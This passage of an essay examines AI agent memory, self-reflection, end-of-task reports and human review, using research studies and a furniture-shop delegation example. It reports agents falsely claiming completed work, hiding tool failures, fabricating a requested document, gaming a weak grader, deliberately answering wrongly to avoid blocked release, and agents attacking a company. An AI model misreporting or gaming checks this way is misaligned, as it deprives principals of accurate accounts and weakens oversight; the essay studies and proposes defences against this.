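Companies have also built such memories into commercial products. IBM uses its system in watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for business assistants. In one recorded run, an assistant submitted an expense claim, found that it had to convert the receipt to another format, and submitted the claim again. A later assistant retrieved this lesson and converted a different receipt before submitting. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic announced a similar feature, called dreaming, in May 2026. The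 feature goes through past sessions at set times and reorganises what the company's agents have stored.

### How memory goes wrong

When a service returned a long list one page at a time, one of IBM's guidelines had the agent keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service sent five items per page by default. The agent therefore mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest of the list, in a task it had completed correctly without memory. Several traces had independently produced this guideline, so the system ranked it highly. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that "support measures recurrence, not correctness". They corrected the wording by hand and say they would not run such a memory unattended without some check for wrong or outdated lessons.

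A wrong lesson can also prevent the agent from discovering the mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that concludes a certain request always fails, so it never tries the request again and never sees it succeed. The same problem arises when a correct lesson becomes outdated. If the expense system began to accept the original format, the assistant would go on converting receipts, and nothing in its traces would show that this was no longer necessary. One proposed remedy is to make the agent cite the specific events behind each lesson, which would at least let someone check the lesson.

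Some of the lessons that agents draw from their attempts rest on a cause of failure that the model made up. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined 121 criticisms by Reflexion agents in 16 simulated households and found that none named the object the agent had to find. The agents stored these false diagnoses and acted on them again, and in some households they did better with no memory. The 16 households do not show how common this is in general. The paper also found repeated wrong diagnoses in four programming problems.

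In other cases the model mistakes a coincidence for a rule. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked Tuesdays with doubling a number. Given a new problem that mentioned Tuesday, it doubled 61 to get 122, recognised that the answer should be 61, and still gave 122.

How developers word the request can also produce false lessons. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which models asked to improve an agent added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions assumed there had been some. An Army facilitator who asks "Why were you late?" takes a similar risk. The risk is greater when the same model attempts the task and reviews the attempt, because, as *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) warns, it may justify an early error instead of correcting it.

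IBM first tested memory in one of its assistants on 50 tasks and found no significant effect. Engineers later discovered that a bug had kept the assistant from saving any new lessons.

### Whether the loop is a debrief

| Part of a debrief | In a solitary self-reflection loop |
|---|---|
| Participants work out the lessons themselves | Present: the model writes its own criticism |
| The aim is improvement | Present |
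| The discussion concerns specific events | Present: the model reads the trace of one attempt |
| There is more than one source of information | Missing or weak |
| People leave with a shared account | Missing: only the agent receives the lesson |
| Someone applies the lesson | Often stronger than in companies: the system puts it into the next attempt |

The missing source of information matters most, because without it the loop is more like a private diary than a debrief. A cockpit video can supply it for a pilot, partly because other people watch the video too, but the model reviews its trace alone. In the mug example, the trace showed that desk 2 had no lamp, but when the model criticized its attempt, it left out its mistake there and blamed the order of its search. A trace also doesn't always show whether the task succeeded.

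Several of the variants above supply a second source. Running the code is the strongest, since the result does not depend on the model's opinion. Tests the model wrote itself are weaker, because a model that misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in its tests. Another option is a separate grader. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes one that compares the agent's work with written criteria without seeing the agent's reasoning, so the agent's justifications cannot influence it. In the company's own tests, this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. A grader that runs on a similar model may still miss the same errors as the agent.

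These variants improve the agent's work, but its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, learns nothing from them. They also cannot reveal that the agent misunderstood what the principal wanted unless the tests or criteria cover that point. An assistant could learn to file an employee's expense claim perfectly under "meals" when she had meant to charge it to a client, and each successful run would strengthen the habit.

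With Dreaming, developers can choose to review changes to the memory before they take effect, and a reviewer might catch a bad rule. But a reviewer who approves "convert receipts before submitting" may not find out that the agent had already submitted one claim twice.

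## What AI agents report when a task is finished

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually sends whoever assigned it a short message about what it did. An employee who asks an assistant to file three expense claims and comes back an hour later will read that message first, and often nothing else. She could open the trace, but it may contain dozens or hundreds of steps. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares someone in her position to a superior who has only a subordinate's report to go on. Unlike a platoon leader at an after-action review, who took part in the exercise, the employee saw none of the work, so she may have no reason to suspect a mistake in the report.

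### What the report should contain

The questions of an after-action review are a good guide to what the agent should report:

| Question in a review | What the agent should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did we set out to do? | The request as the agent understood it | File three restaurant receipts under "meals" |
| What happened? | What it did, with evidence for each claim | Two claims submitted, with the system's confirmation numbers |
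| Why did it happen that way? | Assumptions and departures from instructions | One receipt had no date, so the agent used the date of the card payment |
| What should happen next? | What is unfinished, and what nobody can undo | The third receipt is unreadable, and the employee cannot withdraw the two submitted claims |

Although the employee knows what she asked for, the first row shows her how the agent understood it. If she meant to charge the meals to a client, she can see the misunderstanding at once. She would probably miss it in a message that read "All claims filed."

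Supporting a report with evidence takes more than linking to the trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a claim of success name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. In one of the paper's cases, an agent had rebuilt a plugin, an add-on to a larger program. The agent tested the plugin alone, with a stand-in for the program, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The agent should have reported that the plugin started in the isolated test and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

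The idea of questioning a machine about its work is older than today's agents. Frasca, Krause and colleagues proposed in *Can You Do This?* (2020) that robots should be able to discuss a mission before, during and after it. They imagined a rescue robot that enters a blocked room through a hole in the wall. Afterwards it explains how it got in, and its instructor tells it to look for such holes in future.

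Their demonstration was simpler. A small humanoid robot listed the steps of a dance and gave its chance of completing them as 0.9. When the instructor paused it midway, it named the previous, current and next steps. After the dance, it could only give a new probability of 0.91667, calculated by treating the 0.9 as five earlier attempts and adding one success. The framework allowed for explanations of failure, but the researchers had not built them yet.

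The robot answered questions about its steps by looking them up in a stored record of its actions. A language model instead writes its report as new text, with no guarantee that the text will match the record of what it did.

### How often the reports are wrong

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents based on 12 models by having them review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers then checked the traces and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

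By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed that its review was complete. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5 percent, and admitted it in only 19.6 percent.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of these defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but they had warned the reader.

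These rates should not be applied to ordinary tasks, since the researchers chose large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues give a better idea of everyday work. They examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and found that 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

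They also classified 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69.3 percent, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version. After objecting, users sent a median of three more messages to sort out the problem. The set excludes errors that nobody noticed, which may be of a different kind.

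*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group of sessions, but only the moments when a developer objected to something. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 percent of these 16,118 episodes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' own accounts of failures, gives a lower share of 10.3 percent for misreported actions. Neither figure is the share of all agent reports that are wrong.

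Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent relative to the number of messages, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reporting. Agents may have improved faster at the work than at describing it. The mix of tools and models also changed over those months, which could explain part of the trend.

How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed runs on a test of customer-service agents. When only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also had to carry out steps, the figure was 3 percent. An agent may be less likely to claim that a phone works when the customer has just reported that it doesn't.

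An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records. All nine claimed completion, and none were among the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that a principal with little time should check the claims of success.

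Developers have begun to look for this behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe its tests of them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

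### False, incomplete or too long

A reader who has the agent's trace can often refute a false claim quickly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files but never run them.

An omission is harder to catch than a false claim, because every sentence in the report may be true. The reader has to compare the report with the request or the trace to notice that something is missing. Which fault is more common varies by model. When its reviews were incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage 59 percent of the time but never left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9 percent. Anyone who counted only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead, although it misled the reader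 more often.

A report has to omit some actions. If it described every one, it would be as long as the log, and the principal would be no better off than if she had read the log itself, where she could easily overlook the one line about a deleted folder. In the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

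So the agent has to choose what to report, and the principal most needs to hear about things she would not expect or cannot reverse. Such a report could still be short. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in the sessions matched a search for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so an agent could list them all. The search would miss other irreversible acts, such as sending an email, but these are probably also uncommon in coding work.

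AI agents seem to describe their actions less accurately when they depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the original plan. The measure is coarse, since a report with four claims yields a very short sequence, and it does not show that the reports were wrong about results. But an employee who reads such a report would be most likely to misunderstand the work when it did not go as expected.

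If developers penalise only false statements, an agent can score well by reporting very little or qualifying everything. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving evaluators three reports on identical work, one overstated, one accurate and one too heavily hedged. Evaluators should give all three the same score for the task, but give the accurate one the highest score for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added an explanatory note in seven places on a website but had missed one. An accurate correction would keep the claim for the other six and name the one it had missed. If the agent withdrew the whole claim, the report would no longer be false, but the user would not learn what was finished.

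### Instructions and automatic checks

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to report problems. Guo and colleagues sabotaged 200 tasks, for example by breaking the tool for opening a file, and gave them to 11 models. When the tool was broken, the models did not report the failure in 62.5 percent of cases on average. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they made one up and saved it under the requested name 45 percent of the time.

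The researchers then told three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual. The share of failures these models concealed in the tasks concerned fell from between 64 and 83 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. Dropping the fixed answer format also helped, perhaps partly because an agent that must reply with a single letter from a list of options has nowhere to mention that it could not open a file. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently, but a space for reporting problems is easy to add.

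Another remedy is to have a second model compare the report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in turn, guided by their list of common errors. It flagged 87 percent of the claims they had judged unfaithful, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent of them.

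Advani had worse results with model judges. None of the five he tested did much better than chance at telling false success from real success, because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message. The two studies used different models and data, so checking claim by claim may not explain the difference in results. Still, Advani's results show that a second model is not a safeguard if it relies on the same signs as a hurried reader.

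### Training models to confess

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. If graders cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, a model gets the same reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of the file reviews they left incomplete.

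OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model makes its admissions in a separate text:

1. The model answers the user, and its answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. An instruction then asks for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including implicit requirements, and assesses whether it did each thing. It also notes uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
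3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. As worded, this is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22 percent of those violations.

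*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats in its answer might not cheat in its confession. Suppose a proper solution to a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. Training will then favour the trick. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so a judge should accept a true admission more than half the time, and honesty will earn a higher reward than denial.

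In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged it. The first model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule.

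OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and later results were mixed. In most tests, training made the model more likely to name its bad behaviour as a failure. The exception was a test in which the model was told that a score above 50 percent would stop its release, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. After training, it often admitted to the wrong answers but not to the reason for them, which an after-action review is also meant to establish.

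### Confessions and the rule against appraisal

Confession training follows the rule that a review should not serve as an appraisal. In one way it is stricter than a military review, because a developer can keep the reward for the confession completely separate from the reward for the task, while a commander cannot forget what a platoon leader admitted.

Some evidence suggests that pressure also affects agents' reports. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case, the instructions stated that the agent would immediately lose marks if it honestly reported that the code was unchanged. The agent had understood the defect but exaggerated how much it had finished. Deception was more common under such pressure in all three of the benchmark's task types.

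Unlike an admission in a good review, which is neither punished nor graded, a model's confession is graded and earns a reward if it is honest. Barak and colleagues liken this to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect the reward for turning himself in and also keep what he gained. A fighter squadron run this way would reward a pilot for admitting that he broke a safety rule to win, and would let the win stand. The squadron would learn about the violation, but the pilot would have no reason to stop. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If developers then used the confessions to decide what to penalise in the next round of training, they would weaken the separation meant to make the confessions honest.

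People also speak openly in a review only if experience has taught them that it is safe, whereas training directly changes what a model writes, whether or not the model trusts a promise of safety. Research on psychological safety is therefore little help in predicting whether confessions will stay honest in more capable models.

A review also has other participants, who can correct someone who is honestly mistaken. The model writes its confession alone, and OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, the cause was almost always genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model had not noticed. An expense assistant that had misunderstood where to charge the meals would sincerely state in its confession that it had met its objective, and the employee could find the mistake only if somebody showed her the confession.

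## Joint review between people and AI agents

If an employee's agent charges her meals to the wrong account, she can find the mistake only by comparing what the agent did with what she wanted. Researchers have built several methods and tools to help people make such comparisons. In the three described here, a person examines the agent's work and draws the conclusions, and the agent takes no part in the discussion.

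### Judging a game-playing agent

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted the Army's method to help people decide when to rely on an AI agent. The agent in the study played a game that the researchers had built inside StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Each of the two players defends two bases, one in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. In every round they buy buildings that produce troops, which march and fight on their own. To choose a purchase, the agent predicted how its opponent would respond, what the board would look like over the next two rounds and how likely it was to win. The person assessing the agent saw part of these predictions in a diagram.

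AAR/AI has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the game and the rules of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and says what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, then sees the agent's diagram.
6. The assessor says what the agent should have done differently and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.
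7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor sums up what they have learned.

As in a before-action review, assessors state their expectations before they see the result. In a first study with 11 students, many said the questions kept their thinking organised. One student already knew such games well enough to follow the agent, and so found the questions unhelpful.

The Army designed its review to spread knowledge within a team, whereas AAR/AI gives knowledge to one person. AAR/AI also takes the agent's objective as given. The assessors knew the agent was trying to win, so they did not have to ask whether it had understood what they wanted.

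### Whether the questions helped people find faults

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. A coin toss decided who would use AAR/AI. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game and searched the same diagrams for faults in its reasoning at two points. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, while the other 32 said only what it had done.

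The diagrams contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two troops of a certain kind in the next round, although the opponent owned only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round. Someone who knew the game could spot this error without knowing anything about AI.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
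| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who report more problems usually find more faults but also raise more false alarms. The AAR/AI group did better on both measures. On average, its members found about three times as many faults as those in the comparison group. Khanna and colleagues write that members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability.

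It is less clear which part of the method helped. The AAR/AI group could label the problems they found and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the other group could move around freely. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on the task. Both groups predicted the agent's next move, so the experiment did not test whether prediction helps. Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to see.

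The diagram showed participants calculations the agent had used to choose its moves, so a mistake in the diagram was a mistake in the agent's reasoning. People who use today's agents lack this advantage, because a language model's account of an earlier decision may give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

### Replaying a shared task

Gu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a tool for reviewing a task that a person and an AI agent have done together, in this case building a house in the video game Minecraft within 15 minutes. Afterwards, the person can watch synchronised videos from both points of view, with marks on the timeline where the agent's behaviour changed. The person can also type questions, which the language model GPT-4 answers from a description of the mission and a log of events. GPT-4 does not see the videos, but it receives the time at which the person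 paused them.

In the researchers' example, the agent keeps chopping wood although the person already has enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase of its plan the agent was in. One of the agents moves to a new phase only when a certain share of the house is complete, so the person might learn that too few walls were up for it to move on. Next time, the person could place blocks earlier instead of waiting for the agent to stop.

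Gu and colleagues did not test the tool on users. They outlined an experiment in which people would build three times, with or without a review after each attempt. The researchers could add random errors to what the agent perceived, decided or did, and see whether people noticed. Fighter squadrons use the same three classes of error. The experiment would also need to check whether the answers were accurate. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour, based on the robot's logs, were clear but not consistently accurate.

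### Checking office work against a diagram

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested their tool, Trace2Flow, with users on the kind of office work that people now delegate to agents. Trace2Flow turns the trace of a finished task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the lines show where its results went next. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

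Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week each reviewed two or three finished tasks, some with the diagram and some without. In both cases they had a description of the work, the prompt, a list of the agent's progress and the final output. Instead of planting errors, the researchers recorded several runs of each task and chose one in which something had gone wrong. The table shows how many reviews correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task.

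| Task | What went wrong | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt mixed up which articles to post and which to file | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books by type | The prompt left out the separate list of non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent added old reviews as well | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
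| All tasks | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

People also understood the work better with the diagram. They answered 82 percent of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57 percent without it.

The diagram was most useful when the instructions were at fault. Across the two tasks with a faulty prompt, participants judged 10 of 11 cases correctly with the diagram and 5 of 12 without it. When the agent itself made the mistake, they judged 5 of 12 correctly with the diagram and 2 of 11 without it. If the prompt fails to request a list, the diagram has a visibly missing branch, but a diagram of the steps can't show that a town in a CV does not exist.

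This is encouraging for joint review, because a principal who notices a fault in her own instructions can write better ones next time. However, Wu and colleagues gave their participants a written description of the intended work, and a real principal may never have put what she wants into words.

Participants did best when they compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 reviews where they did this, but in only one of the ten where they looked only at the output. They judged incorrectly both times they looked only at the diagram. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the final sheet, one of them marked "fit", and assumed that the agent had done its job.

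The researchers did not tell anyone to cross-check, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Every run also contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The study cannot show how often people with the diagram would reject correct work.

### Several organisations reviewing one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which wrote a technical post-mortem (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published another. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view, which they presented in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on the agents' transcripts and messages, but OpenAI defined which dates counted as the incident,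 according to Greenblatt (2026).

Few delegated tasks could justify so much effort, but a principal can still keep a record that somebody else could examine.

### A proposed loop

The following loop is a proposal. Its parts have some support from the research on people and agents, but none of the studies above tested them together.

1. **Restate the purpose.** Before starting, the agent says what the task is for. The principal also asks what it would do if the obvious plan failed, after writing down the answer she expects.
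2. **Keep a trace.** The system records the agent's steps and results where the agent cannot edit them.
3. **Check the report.** The principal, or a separate checker, compares the agent's claims with the trace. The principal also compares the result with the purpose.
4. **Locate the misunderstanding.** The principal and the agent look for the earliest point at which they understood the task differently. Each says what the instruction meant at that point.
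5. **Write down the lesson.** The principal adds it to the agent's standing instructions, the text it receives at the start of every task, and includes the reason.
6. **Test it.** The next task should include a case in which copying the last correction would give the wrong result.

The question about a failed plan comes from the battalion experiment. It matters at least as much with an agent, because an agent can restate a purpose in new words even more easily than an officer can.

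Step 3 needs both comparisons because an agent's report can match the trace even when the agent did the wrong job. Step 5 differs from the memory some agents build for themselves because the principal decides the lesson and can remove it later.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose Nadia runs a furniture shop. On Monday she asks an agent to contact the suppliers of 12 late orders and put the new delivery dates in a spreadsheet.

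The agent replies that the purpose is to keep the spreadsheet up to date. Nadia explains that she will use the dates on Thursday morning to tell customers when to stay at home. She then asks what the agent would do if a supplier had not answered by Wednesday evening. She has written down "tell me, so I can phone them", but the agent says it would send a reminder on Thursday. That would be too late for her calls, so she spends a minute clearing up the misunderstanding and asks it to send her a list of unanswered emails by five o'clock on Wednesday.

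On Wednesday the agent reports that suppliers have confirmed new delivery dates for 11 orders and that one supplier has not replied. A checker compares the report with the trace and finds an email supporting every date. Nadia still opens two of the emails herself. In one, the supplier writes that a table will arrive on the 14th, which the spreadsheet lists as its delivery date. But the table will only reach her warehouse that day, and her van needs another two days to get it to the customer.

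Nadia asks the agent what it took "delivery date" to mean, rather than why it entered the wrong date. The agent answers that it took the term to mean the day the goods reach the shop.

The trace fits this answer. It shows that the agent read the emails and copied the dates correctly but never opened the customers' order forms, where it might have seen the term used differently. A fighter pilot leading this debrief would probably attribute the error to the briefing. Nadia's staff know what she means by "delivery date" because they load the van, so she had never needed to define it.

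Nadia can also test the explanation. She saves the suppliers' replies, makes a copy of the spreadsheet and has the agent fill it in several times with a definition of the term and several times without one. If the agent gets the dates right only with the definition, the ambiguity was probably the cause. This test would be hard to run with an employee, who would remember the conversation, but an agent can start again without any memory of it.

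Her first idea for a standing instruction is "Add two days to the supplier's date." This would correct all 11 dates, but it does not explain what they are for. She writes this instead:

> "Delivery date" means the day the customer receives the goods. We use it to tell customers when to be at home. If the supplier gives a different date, work out the customer's date or ask me.

The following week, one of the late orders is a sofa that the manufacturer will send straight to the customer. If the agent adds two days, it has learned only to repeat the correction, and the customer will wait at home on the wrong day. If it leaves the manufacturer's date unchanged, it has probably understood what Nadia meant.

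Nadia has also learned that when she gives instructions, she tends to describe the work but leave out what she will do with the result, and that she uses at least one ordinary term in a way only her staff would understand. She can apply both lessons when instructing a new employee or a different agent.

### What the loop would cost

If the agent saves Nadia an hour and her review takes 20 minutes, she is still better off, but doing the review every week would use up a third of the time saved. She could keep the full loop for new kinds of task, surprising results and irreversible actions, and check a couple of rows in routine work. She should choose some of those rows at random so that she also reviews apparent successes.

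It is also hard to know when an agent should interrupt the user. According to research cited by Wu and colleagues, an agent that often asks for confirmation creates more work for the user, while one that waits until the end may build on an early mistake. The question before the start is a compromise, since it takes little effort and comes before the agent has sent anything.

A more serious problem is that the agent may give a plausible but wrong explanation. It could have confused two columns and then, when Nadia asked about the term, given a sensible definition that happened to fit the dates. Her repeated runs guard against this, but they take time and only work for tasks she can safely repeat. In other cases, she should treat the agent's explanation as a guess and give more weight to the trace.

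Diagrams can mislead too. Trace2Flow uses a language model to reconstruct the steps from the trace, and Wu and colleagues checked the results only on the tasks in their study. A tidy diagram with a wrong connection might convince Nadia more easily than a messy log, which is another reason to open the original emails.

The loop becomes much harder to keep up when one principal has many agents. Reviewing twenty agents for ten minutes each would take more than three hours a day. Agents that do similar work could share standing instructions, so one review would benefit all of them, but a mistaken lesson would also spread to all of them at once. Agents that give one another instructions may also misunderstand each other in ways the principal never sees. She could ask the last agent in the chain to state the purpose of the task and compare its answer with her original request.

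Finally, the lessons may not carry over to a new model. The standing instructions are ordinary text, so Nadia can give them to the new model, but it may interpret the same words differently. Some instructions may exist only to correct a habit of the old model, and could make the new one worse. Nadia can prepare by saving a few past tasks, including the table and the sofa, and running them again whenever the model changes. Her sense of what the old agent was likely to misread will be out of date, so she will have to review the new agent's work more closely for a while.
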